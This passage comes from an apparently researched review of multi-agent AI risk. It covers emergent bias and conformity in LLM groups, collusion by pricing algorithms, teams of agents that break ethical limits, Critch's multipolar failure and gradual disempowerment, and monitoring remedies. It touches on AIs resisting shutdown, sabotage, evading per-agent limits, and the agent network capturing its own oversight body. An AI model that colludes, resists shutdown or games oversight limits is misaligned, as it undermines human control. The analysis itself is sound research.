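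The results for multiple-choice questions have a similar problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would often choose them too. Comparing models with people helps to show whether models choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting or because the models are similar. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses were much more similar to one another than people's were.

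These studies show that it would be unsafe to multiply two models' failure rates as if their failures were independent, though none measured whether models from different developers would sabotage software or seek power at the same time. The studies don't justify treating the models as one unit either, because a hidden fault in one developer's training data may not exist in the other's. An assessor could instead give both models the same difficult tasks and measure how often they fail together.

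### Would more capable AI act more like one agent?

Some researchers expect the inconsistency of current models to disappear as AI improves. If an AI would pay to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A, someone could repeat these trades and keep taking its money. Developers would want to train out such weaknesses, and an AI that could modify itself might remove them too. An AI that keeps the same goal would also do better on long projects.

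Hägele and colleagues reply that making a system pursue one fixed goal takes considerable effort, and that this may get harder as the system becomes more capable. They also report a survey in which one group ranked various AIs, humans, other beings and organisations by intelligence, while others ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings were subjective, and an intelligent person may seem incoherent only because they pursue more goals.

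Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) points out a gap in the argument from exploitation. An agent can avoid the circle of trades without having a single goal. Suppose it refuses to trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Nobody can exploit it with these trades, but no *utility function*, a single score for each outcome, fully describes its preferences, because it neither prefers one pizza to the other nor is indifferent between them.

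Wentworth describes such an agent as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over any trade. Similarly, traders who each maximise their own utility can produce a financial market that nobody can exploit, although the market as a whole does not maximise anything. An AI could therefore be very capable and still behave more like a committee than one person.

Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) reconsiders this conclusion. A committee whose members can all use vetoes may miss deals that would benefit everyone in advance. Suppose two trades are equally likely to come up tomorrow:

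| Trade | Gain for subagent A | Gain for subagent B |
|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | −1 |
| Y | −1 | +3 |

If the subagents decide tomorrow, one of them will veto whichever trade comes up, and both will gain nothing. If they agree today to accept either trade, each can expect to gain 1. After enough agreements like this, the committee would behave as if it were maximising a single utility function that includes both members' interests.

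The subagents can reach such agreements only if they can foresee the trades and trust each other to keep their word. An agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid exploitation without developing a single goal if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down, although it may still miss some gains.

The debate affects at least one safety proposal. *The Shutdown Problem* recommends training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful but do not resist being shut down. The effects of this training are more likely to last if capable agents can keep their preferences incomplete without losing much than if they tend to complete them through internal agreements.

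The subagents in this debate are parts of one agent, but the same reasoning applies to a team of instances. A thousand instances that cannot communicate cannot make a deal. If their employer gives them shared memory and lets them send messages and make binding agreements with one another, they could act much more like one agent, even if their weights don't change.

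## Harm from many AIs when no single one is at fault

AI instances can cause harm together without sharing a plan, even if each one passes every test its developer sets. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed that a group of language models can develop a bias that a single model does not show.

Groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each meeting, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see what had happened in its last five meetings, but its instructions did not mention a group. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models.

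Every group, including those of 200, came to agree on one of the ten letters available. Any letter would have worked equally well, but groups settled on some far more often than others.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two options, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference. By their third meeting, agents picked M 56.3 per cent of the time, and groups then tended to settle on M.

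The bias came from how the model responded to mixed experience. An agent that played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, picked M next 85 per cent of the time. In the mirror-image case, where it played Q first and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Each agent that returned to M made the next agent more likely to meet an M, so the difference grew until the whole group agreed.

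A few stubborn agents could sometimes overturn a settled choice. The share needed ranged from 2 per cent of the group (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter.

A naming game is limited evidence about real harm, because it doesn't matter which letter wins. The agents also met at random and were all copies of one model. The claim that single models show no bias holds only for agents with empty memories. The 85 and 45 per cent figures describe how a single agent responds to a particular history, so a tester could have found the bias without running a group, by giving one agent the right histories. Five meetings have 1,024 possible histories with two letters but 10 billion with ten letters, so running the group is probably the easiest way to find out which ones matter.

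The number of agents matters too. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or override the model's preference. It also finds that the effect of group size is not linear, so a test on 24 agents may be a poor guide to how 24,000 would behave.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

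*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They fail to cooperate |
| Conflict | Different, but partly shared | They fail to cooperate |
| Collusion | Usually different | They cooperate when people want them to compete |

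Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination by training one version of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. When they put both on the same simulated road, the trained versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions. Either trained version would have passed a test on its own country's rules. A message between the cars could have solved the problem, and the researchers expect such failures to become rarer as AIs communicate better, except where there is no time to communicate.

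Their example of conflict is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which language models share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. This is a less clear case of harm without individual fault, because a model that empties a lake of fish it will need next month may be planning badly.

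The example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in areas with two competing stations. The algorithms were much simpler than today's AI agents, and the researchers inferred collusion from the margins rather than from any record of an agreement.

### Larger groups and newer models

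*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 50 copies of one model that chose between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one agent saw which opinion every other agent held and then stated its own. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

Almost all the results fitted one formula. Let m be the first opinion's lead, from −1 if nobody holds it to 1 if everybody does. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is

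P = ½ × {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own preference.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks the first opinion 60 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group hold the second opinion, an agent picks the first only 4 per cent of the time. The group therefore stays at about 96 per cent support for the second opinion, although every agent leans slightly towards the first. With β at 2, the majority would switch to the first opinion without outside intervention only if agents in an evenly split group picked it more than about 74 per cent of the time.

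More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs could trap groups of Gemma 3 27B in this way, compared with 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT. A group can also stay trapped after the cause is gone. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50, the group changed its view on a question about gender and kept the new view after the stubborn agents had gone. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

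De Marzo and colleagues call a group of agents misaligned if it settles on the opposite of the view it would reach if opinions started evenly split. The agents don't act on their opinions, so the experiment shows how a group can get stuck on such a view, but not that it would cause harm.

Single-agent tests can predict some group failures, at least in simple cases. Once De Marzo and colleagues knew how an agent responded to majorities of different sizes, they could predict which groups would get stuck. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) therefore goes too far in asserting that single-agent safety tests cannot predict what happens when agents interact. Ordinary safety tests, however, do not measure how an agent responds to majorities.

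In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested single agents and teams on 12 tasks closer to office work. The teams, which acted as a consultancy or a software company, were better at achieving business goals but worse at keeping to the standards of behaviour their models were supposed to follow. Agents that worked on a narrow part of a task overlooked ethical limits on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. For example, one agent might make a product cheaper but less safe, while another writes an advertisement for it without knowing about the change.

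Adding well-behaved agents does not always make a group safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations in 16 languages that varied the share of agents instructed to behave safely. A larger share reduced what the paper calls "collective pathology" in eight languages, including English, and increased it in the other eight, including Japanese. The safety instructions were text at the start of a prompt, so the result may not apply to models that developers have trained to be safe.

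The results can also depend on what an observer measures. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes Emergence World, a simulated town where ten agents work, vote and make laws, and can also steal and burn down buildings. A town run by Grok was extremely violent and lost all ten agents within four days. A Gemini town was also extremely violent but kept all ten, while a GPT-5-mini town had little violence but lost all ten. Someone who monitored only violence would have thought the GPT-5-mini town much safer than the Gemini one. With so few towns, chance could explain much of the difference between models.

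### Production that no one steers

Some researchers think the right unit for analyzing the largest risks is the whole economy or society. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) assumes that companies work faster when they hand decisions to AI, that slower companies lose out, and that regulators cannot keep up.

In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that does the work of managers. The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Eventually they supply each other with materials, machines and electricity, and need nothing from anyone else. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, society depends on the companies too much to shut them down.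 The companies then gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Critch tells several versions of the story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, and banks are either left behind or become automated themselves. All the versions end the same way because competition favours whoever automates the next step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if different people lead or someone wanders off and has to catch up. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would change who automates the next step, but not the outcome.

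The weak point in the argument is the claim that the companies would stop serving their owners. An owner could let a company compete and still claim part of what it makes, and the cost might be small. Suppose one company spends 5 per cent of its returns on people, which makes its growth rate 5 per cent lower than its rivals'. When the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, it has grown about 6,300-fold and is still 63 per cent of their size.

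Critch's argument is stronger if human control takes time as well as money. If requiring the owners' approval for decisions halves the company's growth rate, the company grows only 100-fold and ends up at 1 per cent of its rivals' size. The story therefore depends heavily on how much human approval slows a company down, which nobody has measured for companies this automated.

### Gradual disempowerment

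*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. People steer these systems openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because they are needed. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, for example, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

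If AI does this work more cheaply, employers will replace people. Wages then fall as a share of the economy, and what people want has less effect on what companies produce. Governments come to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages and, like states that live on oil revenue, have less reason to listen to their citizens. Automating the police and army would also remove people who might refuse orders, a risk that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes too. But gradual disempowerment can happen without a plot, even when every AI is doing exactly what its user asked.

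Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one system can weaken another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer depended on them.

The comparison with oil states is imperfect, since Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, but Norway still needed its people as workers, officials and soldiers. A more serious objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. Mass unemployment could shrink the market for AI products, and unrest could shut down chip factories and data centres. This is a reason to doubt that the process would run to the end and become permanent, but it offers less reassurance about how much harm could happen before the process stopped.

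### General intelligence from limited agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that AGI might first appear as a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. The paper assumes that agents have uneven skills, that specialised agents are often cheaper than the best general model, and that common technical standards let agents find and hire one another.

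In one example, an agent has to write a financial report. It asks a second agent to search for company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses them. None of the four could produce the report alone. If enough agents with different skills were linked in this way, the network could do any task people routinely do. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone released better software for dividing work among agents. Nobody would have tested the network for safety, because it was not built on purpose.

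The premise about uneven skills has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not manage software tasks that take a person three hours. By late 2026, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If one model can do every part of a job, the first AGI is more likely to be a product that its developer can test than a network of cheap specialists, though such networks might still be common.

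A network that can do any task may also lack goals of its own. An automated company might settle disagreements among its agents well enough to have consistent aims, but a market of unrelated agents probably would not. Such a market could still cause harm, as the petrol stations did, without any collective plan to do so.

### If every AI served its user

Critics reply that these arguments draw attention away from the main danger, which is that individual AIs will not do what their users want. They argue that an aligned AI would warn its owner of an approaching disaster, help negotiate an agreement and check that others kept to it, so an AI that merely kept its owner happy from day to day would not be aligned. A few governments hold most of the world's economic and military power, so once their own AIs had warned them, these governments could force companies to slow down.

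A warning may not be enough, though. Suppose five companies fish in the same waters. Each can take an extra catch worth 10 to itself, but each extra catch reduces the value of every company's future catch by 3, including its own. An honest AI would tell its owner that if all five take the extra catch, each will end up 5 worse off. But it would also have to say that the owner will be 7 better off taking it than not, whatever the others do. The companies need an agreement that someone can enforce. Aligned AIs could make such an agreement easier to reach, but they cannot enforce it by themselves.

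The reply is weakest when the harm falls on people the AIs don't serve. The owners of the German petrol stations gained from higher margins, so a pricing AI that served them perfectly would have had no reason to report the harm.

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Suppose a board tells its AI to work faster and stop asking for approval. If an AI that obeys counts as aligned, Critch's story can happen with aligned AIs. If an aligned AI must also protect the board's long-term interests, the story can happen only if individual AIs are misaligned.

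The two sides still make different predictions.

| Situation | If individual AIs are the main problem | If the system is the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single models become better aligned | Group failures become rarer too | Group failures continue |
| AIs warn their users about a shared danger | Users agree on limits | Users carry on until a rule binds their rivals |
| Investigators study a disaster | They find AIs that acted against their users | They find AIs that did what their users wanted |

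An experiment could test the second row by having people manage a shared resource, as in GovSim, with AI advisers. In some groups the advisers would only carry out orders. In others they would also warn of a collapse, and in the rest they could also arrange binding agreements. The result would support the critics if warnings alone saved the resource, and Critch and Kulveit and colleagues if only binding agreements did.

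The existing experiments do not settle whether many AIs can cause harm when no single one is at fault. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the agents failed as a team, but an agent that forgets an ethical limit has also failed individually. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the agents had no users to warn.

### Three remedies and what each would miss

Safety tests, rules for interaction and market monitoring each protect a different unit.

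| Remedy | Unit | A failure it could catch | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one model at a time | The model | An agent that steals to finish its task | Two cars that follow different rules and block an ambulance |
| Rules for how agents interact | The exchange between agents | Agents that fix prices by sending messages | Pricing algorithms that raise prices together without any messages |
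| Monitoring whole markets | The market | An unexplained rise in profit margins | One agent that cheats a few customers |

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents pass safety tests before they can trade. For risky tasks, agents would pay a deposit, which they would lose if they behaved badly. Automatic brakes, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading if activity rose suddenly, and overseers would look for clusters of agents that were becoming unusually capable.

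An owner could evade a limit on each agent by splitting trades among several agents. Under a limit that stops any agent making more than 1,000 trades a minute, an owner could run 20 agents that make 900 each, for a total of 18,000. Tomašev and colleagues propose linking every agent to a legal owner, including agents that other agents create, which would let a regulator add up each owner's trades. They also propose keeping some limits secret because they expect agents to learn to stay just below any known limit.

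Deciding who should set the rules is harder. *Guardrails Between Agents* notes that many tasks involve agents from several organisations, such as a buyer and a seller, and that no single party controls all of them or has the trust of all of them. Rules against collusion also have to allow useful cooperation, which *Institutional AI* (2026) lists as an open problem.

Market monitoring can miss slow changes as well as small ones. During gradual disempowerment, prices might fall and the economy might grow quickly, so the usual economic indicators would look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring AI's share of GDP and its share of major corporate decisions. They also propose limiting AI's role in some areas, but they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps because countries that adopted them could fall behind others.

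Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that AI judges could decide whether an agent has done its job properly, but a judge that runs on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots. Their plan would need a central body to register agents, keep records and operate the brakes. They warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could take control of this body and switch off the protections or turn them against others.
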